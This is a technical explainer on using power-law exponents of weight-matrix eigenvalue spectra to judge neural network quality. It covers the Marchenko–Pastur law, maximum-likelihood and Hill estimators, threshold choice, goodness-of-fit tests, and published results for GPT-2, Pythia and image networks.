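# Power-law exponents of weight-matrix spectra as a scale-invariant measure of language model quality

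## What does the power-law exponent of a weight matrix measure?

The power-law exponent of a weight matrix, written α, measures how the largest eigenvalues of one layer of a neural network are spread out. Anyone with the network's weights can compute it without training or test data and without running the network. Charles Martin, who runs the firm Calculation Consulting, and Michael Mahoney, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, began this line of work with *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They and their co-authors later proposed α as a measure of how well a network has learned.

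People claim that α separates poorly trained models from well-trained ones, and also that it ranks models that are all well trained. The second claim is much stronger, and evidence for the first is not enough to support it.

### Weight matrices and their spectra

A neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. The main operation in most layers is matrix multiplication, which multiplies a list of M numbers by a grid of learned numbers, the weight matrix W, to produce a list of N numbers. A large language model contains hundreds of these matrices. Training starts from random entries and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the model's errors on the training data.

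A matrix stretches some input directions more than others. If W has M columns and at least as many rows, it has M perpendicular input directions that stay perpendicular after multiplication by W. The stretch factor along each one is a singular value of W. The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues λ of the matrix WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged. These eigenvalues form the layer's spectrum, and papers call their histogram the empirical spectral density, or ESD. A large eigenvalue means the layer responds strongly to the corresponding direction. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of all the squared weights, so the spectrum shows how the layer divides that total among its directions.

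Before training there is nothing to divide unevenly, and random matrix theory gives the histogram in advance. Suppose the entries of W are independent random draws with mean zero and variance σ², and let Q = N/M be the ratio of the longer side to the shorter. Divide WᵀW by N to keep the numbers comparable across sizes. The Marchenko–Pastur law then states that, for a large matrix, the eigenvalues fill the interval between

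λ₋ = σ²(1 − 1/√Q)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + 1/√Q)²

with density

ρ(λ) = (Q / 2πσ²) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ

and that the density outside the interval is zero. For a square matrix with σ² = 1 the interval runs from 0 to 4. For a matrix four times as long as it is wide it runs from 0.25 to 2.25. The entries need not follow a bell curve; any distribution in which extreme values are rare enough leads to the same shape.

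The law is useful because its upper edge is sharp. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the journal version of their 2018 report, Martin and Mahoney estimate that chance moves the largest eigenvalue by at most about 0.02 in layers of the size they study. An eigenvalue well beyond the edge is therefore strong evidence that the weights are no longer ordinary independent random numbers.

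Their examples, all from image recognition, show what training does to the edge. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the eigenvalues of one 512 × 512 layer initially lay between 0 and about 3.2. After training, most of the histogram kept its shape, but a few eigenvalues had moved past the edge, the largest to about 7.2. The sum of the squared weights had hardly changed. The change in the eigenvalues was larger in LeNet5, a 1998 network for recognizing digits, which they retrained. In one of its layers, the Marchenko–Pastur curve still fitted the bulk up to about 3.5, but beyond that came a thin shelf of eigenvalues and then isolated outliers reaching about 25. In the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, a much larger network from 2012, the eigenvalues reached about 30, not much more than in LeNet5, but the histogram had no visible edge. It sloped gradually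 from the bulk into a long tail, with no gap between "random" and "learned" eigenvalues. The exponent α is meant to capture the shape of this decline, which distinguishes the two layers much more clearly than the size of the largest eigenvalue does.

### Power laws and heavy tails

A quantity follows a power law when its density falls as a fixed power of its size. For the spectrum of a layer this means

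ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α) for λ ≥ λ_min,

where λ_min is the threshold at which the tail begins. Only the eigenvalues above the threshold enter the description; the bulk below it can have any shape. Doubling λ divides the density by 2^α, whatever value of λ one starts from, so the tail becomes a straight line of slope −α when both axes of the histogram are logarithmic. In practice a fitting program chooses the threshold and the exponent together.

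The exponent controls how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. Under an ideal power law the share of the tail lying above k times the threshold is k^(1−α). With α = 2, 10 per cent of the tail lies above ten times the threshold. With α = 5, the share is 0.01 per cent. In a layer whose tail holds 500 eigenvalues, the first exponent leads one to expect about 50 beyond that point and the second leads one to expect none. The tail with α = 2 is the heavier of the two. (The direction is easy to get backwards: a *smaller* exponent means a *heavier* tail.)

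Multiplying every weight in the layer by a constant c multiplies every eigenvalue and the threshold by c². The ratios between eigenvalues don't change, so neither does α. The exponent therefore measures the shape of the eigenvalue distribution, regardless of how large the weights are.

The heavy tail in a trained matrix's spectrum must come from correlations between the weights, that is, from how they are arranged relative to each other, rather than from a few enormous weights. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025), a long theoretical paper that tries to derive α from statistical physics, reports that the entries of trained layers almost always fit a Laplace distribution, whose extremes die away exponentially. A matrix of independent draws from that distribution would have a spectrum that follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, with a sharp edge. Randomly shuffling the entries of such a trained matrix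 should therefore remove most of the tail, even though the weights themselves stay the same.

After training, α measures how quickly the strength of a layer's response falls off across its strongest directions. The calculation doesn't involve language, data or accuracy, so any link to the model's quality has to be established by observation or by a separate theory.

### What "quality" means

In this literature, a model's quality means its performance on examples it did not see in training. For a classifier, this is usually measured by test accuracy, the share of new examples it labels correctly, or test error, the share it gets wrong. For a model that predicts text, the measure is often perplexity, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 words. For translation models, the measure is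 the BLEU score, which counts overlaps between the model's output and human reference translations.

Older research on measures of this kind aimed instead to predict the generalization gap, which is test error minus training error. A model with a smaller gap can still have a higher test error. Suppose one model errs on 20 per cent of its training examples and 25 per cent of its test examples, and another errs on 5 per cent and 15 per cent. The gaps are 5 and 10 points, so a measure that ranked gaps perfectly would favour the first model, although the second makes fewer mistakes on new examples.

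Yang, Theisen, Martin, Mahoney and colleagues (2022) argue in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* that the distinction between test error and the generalization gap (test error minus training error) matters more for language than for images. Image classifiers often reach a training error near zero, so the two are nearly equal. Language models usually cannot fit their huge training sets that closely. In their experiments, measures that ranked models well by gap often put them in the opposite order from their test errors. Advocates of α want it to track test error directly.

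α can predict test error only to a limited extent, because each layer has a single α, while the same model can be good at translation and poor at arithmetic. Yang and colleagues concede that a measure computed without data should not be expected to correlate with test error universally. They hope it works within certain classes of models, such as successive stages of training or a family of pretrained models.

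### Why anyone would want a measure without data

People usually judge a model by testing it, and a good test measures quality more directly than any property of the weights could. The reason to use α is that testing is sometimes difficult or incomplete. Many people use models that someone else trained. The training sets of language models are typically gathered from across the web and, as Yang and colleagues point out, are hard for outsiders to obtain. Without the training data, outsiders cannot use any measure that compares a model's behaviour on that data with its behaviour elsewhere.

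Cost is another reason. Martin and Hinrichs describe companies in search, advertising and trading that have several candidate models that seem equally good but can test only some of them, because a live test takes time and money and may harm the business. They also consider people who fine-tune an open model on a small dataset of their own and may overfit it without noticing. Unlike a test score, which covers the whole model, α is measured for each layer, so it might also show which part went wrong.

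Researchers have already built on that last possibility. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) lists methods that use α or related measures to decide how much of each layer to prune, to set a separate learning rate for each layer, or to choose when to stop training. If α turned out not to be reliably connected with quality, these methods would need another rationale, even where they improve results.

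### The proposal and its ranges

Martin and Mahoney named their theory heavy-tailed self-regularization (HT-SR). Regularization is any restraint that keeps a model from just memorising its training data, and they proposed that training itself provides such a restraint, with a heavy-tailed spectrum as the sign of it. A short conference version, *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), speculated that all large, well-optimised networks would show heavy-tailed self-regularization. The restriction to large networks is needed because their retrained LeNet5 had outliers instead of a heavy tail, yet still classified 99.25 per cent of its test digits correctly.

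Two kinds of observation motivated the idea. Martin and Mahoney found heavy tails in nearly every large pretrained network they examined, including both language and image models; the three fully connected layers of AlexNet had exponents of about 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02. They also trained a miniature AlexNet repeatedly, reducing the batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update) from 500 to 2. As the batches got smaller, the spectra changed from random-looking to heavy-tailed and test accuracy rose. Because only the batch size varied, the experiment cannot show that heavier tails accompany better performance when other things change.

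From there the proposal became quantitative: the smaller the exponent, within limits, the better the model. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020), which Mahoney wrote with Liam Hodgkinson, still put it conditionally, with the words "If true". WeightWatcher, an open-source program from Martin's firm, made the exponent easy to compute, and a rule of thumb grew up around its output:

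| α of a layer | Name in HT-SR | Proposed reading |
|---|---|---|
| above 6 | weakly heavy-tailed | undertrained |
| 2 to 6 | heavy-tailed | well trained, and better towards 2 |
| below 2 | very heavy-tailed | suspect, possibly overfit |

Some versions of the rule put the upper limit of the good range closer to 4. Martin and Hinrichs treat α = 2 as the ideal value for a layer. They report that 80 to 90 per cent of the layers in large, well-trained networks have an α between 2 and 6, and that values below 2 are rare in the best of these networks.

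These are claims to be tested, and some of the boundaries have better support than others. At the upper end, Martin and Hinrichs call an exponent above 6 uninformative for matrices of the size they simulated, because so little of the tail remains to fit. A layer with α = 12 is therefore not obviously worse trained than one with α = 8. At the lower end, they justify the special role of 2 partly by stating that the variance of the power law is infinite below it. But for the density λ^(−α), the variance is infinite for every α up to 3, a range that includes two of AlexNet's three layers. The mean does change at 2, since it is finite above that value and infinite at or below it. A real layer has finitely many eigenvalues, so their mean and variance are always finite, and either argument can only suggest where problems might start.

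If the middle band is wide enough to contain most layers of most competent models, those models can be ranked only by differences within the band, perhaps between an average exponent of 3.1 and one of 3.4.

An exponent inside the band does not by itself show that a layer was trained well. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 small networks to read digits and found average exponents between about 3.8 and 4.8 in every layer, as the rule predicts. They then drew 10,000 random initialisations of a single untrained 512 × 512 layer. Most had exponents outside the band, but a small but non-negligible share fell between 2 and 6. A single layer with α in this range is therefore weak evidence that the layer was trained. If many layers all fell in the band, chance would be a less likely explanation.

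## How is the exponent computed for a layer and for a whole model?

To compute α, a program finds the spectrum of each weight matrix in a model, fits a power law to the spectrum's tail and averages the exponents across the model. Most studies that report α use WeightWatcher. Martin's firm holds the copyright to the program and distributes it under the Apache 2.0 licence. Mason-Williams and colleagues, who disagree with Martin, also measured their exponents with WeightWatcher, so different software can't explain the disagreement.

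### From weights to an exponent

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, describe the procedure they ran on hundreds of public models. They ignore the biases, which are constants that a layer adds after the multiplication, and work only with the matrices. For a matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, the steps are:

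1. Compute the M singular values of W.
2. Square them to get the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW.
3. Try many values of the threshold λ_min. For each one, fit α to the eigenvalues at or above it, and compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, which is the largest gap between the fitted and the observed cumulative distributions.
4. Keep the threshold with the smallest KS distance, together with its α.

The model's mean exponent ᾱ is the plain average over its L matrices, ᾱ = (α₁ + … + α_L)/L. Some authors divide WᵀW by N before computing the eigenvalues, which does not change α. In image networks, a convolutional layer holds a four-dimensional block of weights, so one must also choose how to turn it into matrices. A layer with 3 × 3 filters yields nine matrices, and Martin and colleagues analyse each separately, mainly because that is the fastest option.

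Steps 3 and 4 use a method that Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman published in 2009 for fitting power laws to any kind of data. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) still describes WeightWatcher's fit as the standard version of their method.

The fit itself uses maximum likelihood: it finds the α that makes the observed eigenvalues most probable. A power law that starts at λ_min and has no upper limit has the density

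ρ(λ) = ((α − 1)/λ_min) · (λ/λ_min)^(−α)

where the factor in front makes the total probability equal to 1. If the n eigenvalues in the tail were independent draws from this density, the logarithm of their joint probability would be, apart from terms without α,

n ln(α − 1) − α Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives n/(α − 1) = Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min), and therefore

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).

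The further the eigenvalues are above the threshold, the larger the sum and the smaller α. The formula uses the eigenvalues directly, so unlike a slope read off a histogram, α doesn't depend on the width of the bars.

### A tail of six eigenvalues

Suppose the tail of a layer consists of the eigenvalues 2, 2.4, 3, 4, 6 and 12, with λ_min = 2. Their ratios to λ_min are 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0, 0.182, 0.405, 0.693, 1.099 and 1.792, which sum to 4.171. So α = 1 + 6/4.171 ≈ 2.44. The largest eigenvalue contributes more than 40 per cent of the sum, but doubling it to 24 would lower α only to 2.23, because the formula uses its logarithm.

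Some papers omit the "1 +". Mason-Williams and colleagues print the estimator as n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min), which gives 1.44 for the same tail. A reader who took this number for α would place the layer in the range that HT-SR associates with overfitting instead of the range it associates with good training. The omission doesn't affect the paper's measured values, because WeightWatcher produced them. The smaller number is the exponent of the cumulative distribution, so the share of the tail above a given λ falls as λ^(−(α−1)).

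*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) estimates α − 1 in this way, but for singular values instead of eigenvalues, so its estimate needs another conversion. If the density of the singular values has exponent a, the density of their squares has exponent (a + 1)/2. In the example, a would be about 3.88.

For n independent draws from a power law, the textbook standard error of α is (α − 1)/√n. Here, with α = 2.44 and six eigenvalues in the tail, the standard error is 1.44/√6, or about 0.59, so a range of two standard errors either way runs from about 1.3 to 3.6. With 500 eigenvalues in the tail and the same α, the standard error would be about 0.06.

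For real layers this figure is only a rough guide. The eigenvalues of a matrix are not independent draws, since they all come from the same set of entries. In random matrices, neighbouring eigenvalues tend to repel each other, which spaces them more evenly than independent draws. The formula also treats the threshold as given, although the program chose it from the same eigenvalues. *Consistency of Hill Estimators in a Linear Preferential Attachment Model* (2017), which deals with growing networks, illustrates how much harder the statistics become without independence. It describes the KS search for independent observations, but for one of its network models it offers only simulations, and no proof, that a closely related estimator approaches the right exponent as the data grow.

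### Where the tail begins

The threshold can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Raising it in the example discards the smallest eigenvalues one by one:

| λ_min | Eigenvalues in the tail | α | KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.44 | 0.17 |
| 2.4 | 5 | 2.53 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.69 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.99 | 0.33 |

Of these four thresholds, the KS search would choose the value 2. In a real layer the choice is often less clear. Mason-Williams and colleagues point out that the KS distance may not have one distinct minimum, which makes the selected threshold sensitive to noise. In one set of their training runs, on a network whose layers mostly had 512 eigenvalues, the average number in the tail varied from about 155 to 182 between passes through the training data. Some of that variation may reflect real changes in the weights, but they regard the count as inherently noisy.

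Yang and colleagues add that the search can make the KS distance smaller just by restricting the fit to a smaller part of the spectrum. (With only six eigenvalues, restricting the fit makes the distance larger, because each eigenvalue is a large step in the observed distribution.) They kept the KS search for plain power laws, but for truncated power laws, whose density has an additional exponential factor that makes it fall faster at large λ, they used WeightWatcher's "fix-finger" method, which places λ_min at the peak of the histogram without searching. Truncated power laws have two parameters to fit, which makes a search over thresholds slow, and Yang and colleagues found the results more stable without one. The exponent from the truncated fits did poorly when they compared models of different widths, and they suspect the fixed threshold was the reason.

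Studies that use the exponent to steer training or compression often prefer the Hill estimator, which dates from 1975. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, write it in a form equivalent to

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λ₍ᵢ₎/λ₍ₖ₊₁₎)

where λ₍₁₎ is the largest eigenvalue, λ₍₂₎ the next largest and so on, and the sum runs over the top k. The user sets k, and the threshold is the next eigenvalue down. This is the maximum-likelihood formula again, except that the eigenvalue at the threshold no longer counts as part of the tail. In the example, k = 5 puts the threshold at 2 and leaves the sum at 4.171, but the numerator drops from 6 to 5 and α from 2.44 to 2.20. In a tail of several hundred eigenvalues that difference is negligible, and what matters is how far down the spectrum k reaches.

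Hu and colleagues defend the Hill estimator by saying that it has performed more reliably in applications. Their examples are TempBalance, which gives each layer its own learning rate, and AlphaPruning, which decides how much of each layer of a language model to remove.

| Way of setting λ_min | Where it is in use |
|---|---|
| KS search | *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*; Martin and colleagues; Mason-Williams and colleagues; Yang and colleagues, for plain power laws |
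| Peak of the histogram (fix-finger) | Yang and colleagues, for truncated power laws |
| Chosen number k of eigenvalues (Hill) | Hu and colleagues; TempBalance; AlphaPruning |

Values of α from different rows of this table are not directly comparable. Suppose that the histogram of the example layer peaks at 0.9, and that the eigenvalues 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 lie between the peak and the old threshold. A plain power law fitted from the peak upwards then uses ten eigenvalues. The logarithms of their ratios to 0.9 sum to 10.454, so α is 1.96 instead of 2.44. The same matrix now has an exponent below 2, which HT-SR treats as a sign of possible overfitting. A Hill estimate with a generous k can shift in the same way. In one layer of a real image network, *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* reports an exponent of about one among the intermediate singular values and about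 two among the largest. Martin and Mahoney's original exponents came from the KS search, so anyone who applies the bands at 2 and 6 to Hill estimates needs to recheck them.

### Which matrices of a language model count

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of many similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The smallest version of GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 blocks with four large matrices each. One of the four, with 2304 rows and 768 columns, is a stack of three 768 × 768 matrices, called the query, key and value matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions influence each other, and the value matrix determines what information passes between them.

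Martin and colleagues analyse the stacked query, key and value weights as a single matrix, while Yang and colleagues analyse the three separately in the translation models they trained. Mason-Williams and colleagues seem to have kept the stack, because they report 49 matrices for the smallest GPT-2. Its twelve blocks contain 48 matrices if each stack is kept whole (four per block), but 72 if each is split (six per block).

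The choice affects ᾱ because every matrix has the same weight in the average, whatever its size. Suppose the query, key and value matrices each have α = 5, the stack also has α = 5, and the other three matrices in the block have α = 3. The block averages 3.5 with the stack and 4 without it. In practice the exponent of the stack also differs from those of its parts. If W stacks W_Q, W_K and W_V, then

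WᵀW = W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K + W_VᵀW_V

and the eigenvalues of this sum depend most on whichever part has the largest weights. Multiplying just one of the three by a constant can therefore change the exponent of the stack, though it changes none of the separate exponents.

Embedding matrices turn each word fragment and its position into a list of numbers. Martin and colleagues leave them out of their averages because of their scale. In GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, the largest eigenvalue λ_max is roughly 10 to 100 in most layers but around 100,000 in the first embedding layer. That is a good reason to exclude this layer from an average of norms or from the weighted exponent α̂, which multiplies each α by log λ_max, but not from ᾱ, since α ignores scale. The shape of the matrix would be a better reason to exclude it from ᾱ, because the aspect ratio influences the fitted exponent and GPT-2's word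 embedding is 50,257 × 768, about 65 times as long as it is wide.

It can be hard to tell which matrices went into an average. For GPT2-large, Martin and colleagues list 146 matrices and report a mean exponent of 3.97, while Mason-Williams and colleagues list 145 and report 4.01. The cause of this 0.04 gap is unclear, but it is larger than the difference between Martin and colleagues' means for GPT2-medium (3.82) and GPT2-xl (3.81). Comparing models with such close averages therefore tells us little unless we use the same version of the program and the same settings for all of them.

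The exponent is hard to fit for small matrices because a matrix has only as many eigenvalues as its shorter side, and the tail contains only some of those. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney skip the last layer of LeNet5, which has only 10 eigenvalues. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's rule of thumb is to have at least 50 observations in the tail. When Mason-Williams and colleagues enforced this minimum on their small networks, the correlation between α before and after training became stronger, which suggests that short tails had caused some of the scatter.

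TempBalance normally leaves out the first and last layers and other layers with few eigenvalues. When Hu and colleagues included them for VGG19, an image classifier, its test accuracy fell from 74.19 to 73.22 per cent. Layers with few eigenvalues are less of a problem in large language models. In LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, the shorter side of every weight matrix is at least 4096, according to Hu and colleagues.

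A few extreme layers may not be apparent from the mean, so some studies also report the share of layers with α below 6. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) gives a mean of 4.18 for a language model with 64 million parameters trained on 118 million tokens (word fragments). In that model, 87.8 per cent of the layers are under 6, so about one in eight is at 6 or above despite the lower mean. For the smallest GPT-2, Mason-Williams and colleagues report a mean of 3.87 ± 0.14. The second number is the standard error of the mean over 49 matrices, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 for individual exponents. This standard deviation measures how much the exponents vary across layers, not how accurately the program fitted each one.

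### Where the estimate is reliable

Martin and colleagues write that the maximum-likelihood method works very well for exponents between 2 and 4, and is adequate but imprecise for smaller and especially for larger ones. Martin and Mahoney had earlier put the usable range at about 1.5 to 3.5, after testing the method on matrices whose exponents can be predicted from theory. They filled 2000 × 1000 matrices with independent random numbers from heavy-tailed distributions, with density proportional to x^(−1−μ). For μ below 4, the spectrum of an infinitely large matrix of this kind has a tail with α = 1 + μ/2.

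The fitted exponents matched this prediction well for μ below 2, where α is below 2. For μ between 2 and 4, where α should lie between 2 and 3, the spectra still looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, but the fitted exponents deviated substantially from the prediction because the matrices were finite. For μ above 4, the fits were unreliable. So even where a power law fits a layer's spectrum well, the fitted α may differ noticeably from the exponent that random matrix theory predicts for very large matrices.

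The formula always returns a value above 1, because n and the sum of logarithms are both positive. *Fitting Power-laws in empirical data with estimators that work for all exponents* (2016) reports simulations with 400 exponents between 0 and 4, each with 10,000 draws from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000. The method of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman became unreliable below an exponent of about 1.5. Low exponents also occur in trained networks. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), which uses WeightWatcher to follow networks that lose their test accuracy late in training, describes a spectrum that was heavy-tailed throughout, with an effective exponent far below 2, and reports that a reliable fit to the tail was very hard to get.

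Large exponents are the more common difficulty in language models. Yang and colleagues found that spectra without a clear straight stretch on logarithmic axes typically had fitted exponents above 4, and they advise against relying on α in such cases. The range that HT-SR associates with good training extends to 6, so estimates in its upper half tend to be less reliable. A difference between 2.5 and 3.5 is therefore better evidence of a real difference in shape than one between 4.5 and 5.5. For exponents far above 6, Martin and colleagues do not trust the exact values but maintain that a large α can still be distinguished from a small one. This may be enough to identify a suspicious layer, but it is too coarse to rank models whose means differ by a few hundredths.

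## Do weight spectra follow power laws, and can layers of different shapes be compared?

The formula for α returns a number for any list of eigenvalues, whether or not they follow a power law. It can also return very different numbers for two untrained matrices that differ only in shape. Both are objections to using α to judge how well a layer was trained.

### How to test a power law

A straight stretch on logarithmic axes is weak evidence for a power law because several other distributions also look almost straight on those axes, as Yang and colleagues point out. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman recommend two tests.

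The first test involves only the power law. Researchers fit it to the tail and record the KS distance, then draw many artificial datasets from the fitted law and fit each one in the same way. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose KS distance is at least as large as the real one. Researchers usually reject the power law if the p-value is below 0.05, because data from a true power law would rarely fit this badly.

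The second test compares the power law with a rival distribution fitted to the same tail. The usual rivals are:

- the exponential, ρ(λ) ∝ e^(−rλ), whose tail is not heavy;
- the exponentially truncated power law, ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−β) e^(−rλ);
- the lognormal, in which the logarithm of λ follows a bell curve;
- the stretched exponential, in which a power of λ replaces λ in the exponent.

The program adds up the differences in log-likelihood,

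R = Σ [ln ρ_power(λᵢ) − ln ρ_rival(λᵢ)],

so a positive R favours the power law. A second p-value gives the probability of an R at least this far from zero if the two distributions were in fact equally good. When it is large, the sign of R means little.

For the six-eigenvalue tail used earlier (2, 2.4, 3, 4, 6 and 12), the best power law has a log-likelihood of −12.15 and the best exponential has −12.39. R is therefore 0.24, which means the data are about 1.3 times as probable under the power law. But the difference in log-likelihood varies so much across the six eigenvalues that the p-value is about 0.8. The exponential, which has no heavy tail, fits about as well as the power law with α = 2.44.

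The best truncated power-law fit always has at least as high a likelihood as the best pure fit, because setting r to zero turns the truncated law into the pure one. The lognormal has a similar advantage, because with a wide enough spread it can imitate a power law above the threshold as closely as one likes. Finding no layers where the pure law fits better than either alternative is therefore not evidence against it. The relevant count is the number of layers that an alternative fits significantly better.

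### Results for image and language models

In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, three physicists at Leipzig University applied both tests to eight layers of image networks. They used 2,500 artificial datasets for each p-value.

| Layer | α | p-value of the power law | Verdict on the pure power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP1024, second layer | 2.51 | 0.002 | rejected |
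| miniAlexNet, second convolutional layer | 2.14 | 0.963 | kept |
| AlexNet, first dense layer | 2.29 | 0.0004 | rejected |
| AlexNet, second dense layer | 2.25 | 0.0004 | rejected |
| AlexNet, third dense layer | 3.02 | 0.999 | kept |
| VGG19, first dense layer | 2.27 | 0.001 | rejected |
| VGG19, second dense layer | 2.19 | 0.0007 | rejected |
| VGG19, third dense layer | 2.07 | 0.059 | rejected; truncated law fits better |

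The three AlexNet exponents match those Martin and Mahoney had published, so the two groups' disagreement is over how to interpret them. All eight exponents also lie between 2 and about 3, where the estimation method works best and where HT-SR places well-trained layers. An α in this range evidently doesn't guarantee that a power law fits the spectrum well.

The physicists also computed the exponent locally, averaging over 20 neighbouring eigenvalues at a time. Under a power law, this local exponent should level off towards the largest eigenvalues, but in the second dense layer of AlexNet it never did. They conclude that the spectra are heavy-tailed but that α is only "a heuristic tool" for describing them rather than a property of the tail.

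The p-values of the two layers that passed the test are suspiciously high, meaning that the real tails lie closer to a power law than nearly all of the artificial ones. Repulsion between eigenvalues would produce this result, because it spaces them more evenly, and evenly spaced values follow a smooth curve more closely than independent draws do. The physicists found such repulsion in the trained layers they examined. If it extends into the tail, the test passes layers too easily, so its rejections are more reliable than its passes. AlexNet's third dense layer also has only 1,000 eigenvalues, compared with 4,096 in each of the other two, so a departure from the power law would be harder to detect there.

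Mason-Williams and colleagues ran likelihood-ratio tests on more models, including language models. For their 100 small digit-reading networks, they pooled each layer's eigenvalues across all the networks, which gave 51,200 values for each of the first five layers. In those layers, the power law fit clearly better than the exponential but clearly worse than the lognormal, the truncated power law and the stretched exponential. In the output layer, it fit worse than even the exponential. Pooling makes the test severe, because with so many values a tiny departure from a power law becomes statistically significant, and because a mixture of power laws with different exponents is not itself a power law. The result shows that the pure power law is not exact in these networks, but a layer from a single network might have passed the test.

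For the large pretrained models, they tested each layer separately. The table gives the results for two sizes of GPT-2 and for Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Each cell lists how many layers the power law fit significantly better, how many the rival fit significantly better, and how many showed no significant difference.

| Rival | GPT2 (49 layers) | GPT2-large (145 layers) | Pythia-1B (64 layers) |
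|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7 / 3 / 39 | 14 / 0 / 131 | 5 / 0 / 59 |
| Lognormal | 0 / 3 / 46 | 0 / 0 / 145 | 0 / 0 / 64 |
| Truncated power law | 0 / 7 / 42 | 0 / 18 / 127 | 0 / 2 / 62 |
| Stretched exponential | 1 / 3 / 45 | 0 / 3 / 142 | 1 / 0 / 63 |

Most of these comparisons are undecided. In GPT2-large, 18 of 145 layers favour truncation, whereas chance would produce at most about seven at a threshold of 0.05. In Pythia-1B, only 2 layers favour it, which is no more than chance would produce. The tests therefore don't rule out a pure power law in most layers of these language models, but only because they can't distinguish it from the alternatives.

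The first row is the most problematic for HT-SR. In about 80 per cent of GPT2's layers and 90 per cent of GPT2-large's, the test could not distinguish the tail from an exponential one, which is not heavy. This is probably largely because the KS search often discards most of the spectrum, leaving few eigenvalues in the tail. Likelihood ratios also compare only two candidates, and both may fit badly. Checking whether they do would require the first kind of p-value for each layer, as in the Leipzig study.

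### The reply from HT-SR

HT-SR's defenders can answer that the theory never required a pure power law. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026), which Mahoney co-wrote, describes HT-SR as allowing either a pure or an exponentially truncated power law. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) likewise describes the heavy-tailed stage of training as a "(possibly truncated) power law". The Leipzig physicists, who favor a truncated fit for VGG19's third dense layer, note that this agrees with what Martin and Mahoney had reported. Evidence for truncation therefore doesn't count against the theory, although it does mean that the α from a pure power-law fit is not the exponent of an exact power law.

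In the translation models that Yang and colleagues trained, many of them poorly tuned, truncated power laws gave steadier fits than pure ones and stayed close to the spectrum where pure ones failed. In large pretrained models, measures from pure fits tracked model quality better than measures from truncated fits, and Yang and colleagues infer that the pure law is the "more natural" description of well-trained models. This evidence is indirect, because a measure can predict quality better without coming from a better-fitting curve. The likelihood tests are compatible with the inference. They show no need for truncation in most layers of GPT2 and GPT2-large, but they do show a need for it in the small digit-reading networks. However, the tests on the small networks used pooled data, so the difference may come from sample size rather than training.

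Switching to truncated fits can mean losing the scale invariance of α. Yang and colleagues often measure quality by the rate r instead of an exponent. They class r as a shape measure, but it depends on scale. Doubling every weight multiplies the eigenvalues by four and divides r by four, unless the program rescales the matrix first.

The other part of the reply is that a bad fit suggests training went badly, because HT-SR predicts that power-law tails emerge as a layer learns. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the KS distance as a measure of quality in its own right. This could make the theory impossible to refute, because if a low α with a good fit means good training and a bad fit means poor training, no spectrum taken alone can count against it.

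The claim remains testable if researchers judge training quality by something other than the spectrum and decide beforehand how large a KS distance counts as bad. Yang and colleagues met the first condition by using translation scores to find the best-tuned model for each amount of training data. They restrict HT-SR's prediction to such models and report that the relation between the exponent and quality can reverse among badly tuned ones. This restriction is legitimate in an experiment, but α was proposed for people who have only the weights, and they cannot check whether a model is well tuned. They would have to judge that from the quality of the fit.

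There is some evidence that passing a power-law test doesn't reliably indicate a better model. All three dense layers of VGG19 failed the Leipzig tests while one of AlexNet's passed, yet VGG19 is the better classifier, with 72.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet against 56.5. This comparison is not decisive, because with thousands of eigenvalues a test can give a low p-value even when the fit is close and the KS distance is small.

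He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, tested this more directly by using the quality of fit to decide when to stop training. They trained three small English-to-Chinese translation models and followed the value matrix of the first attention layer in each, chosen because its heavy tail was the most pronounced and stable. They count the tail as heavy when the KS distance is below 2/√n, where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail. This limit is generous, since the textbook 5 per cent limit for a distribution fixed in advance is about 1.36/√n. Their rule is to stop when the KS distance is furthest below their limit, which they take to be the point of best generalization.

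The rule stopped the three models after 100, 100 and 50 passes through the training data, but all three would have kept improving. By pass 205 the validation loss, a measure of error on held-out text, had fallen by less than 1.5 per cent in the two smaller models and from 2.10 to 2.02 in the largest. In the largest model α was 9.92 after the first pass, 2.44 after pass 50 and 3.13 after pass 200. The exponent easily separated the barely trained model from the trained one, but over the last 150 passes it rose, which was the wrong direction, while the model got slightly better. The rule may still be a sensible way to save computing time, but its peak did not mark the best model.

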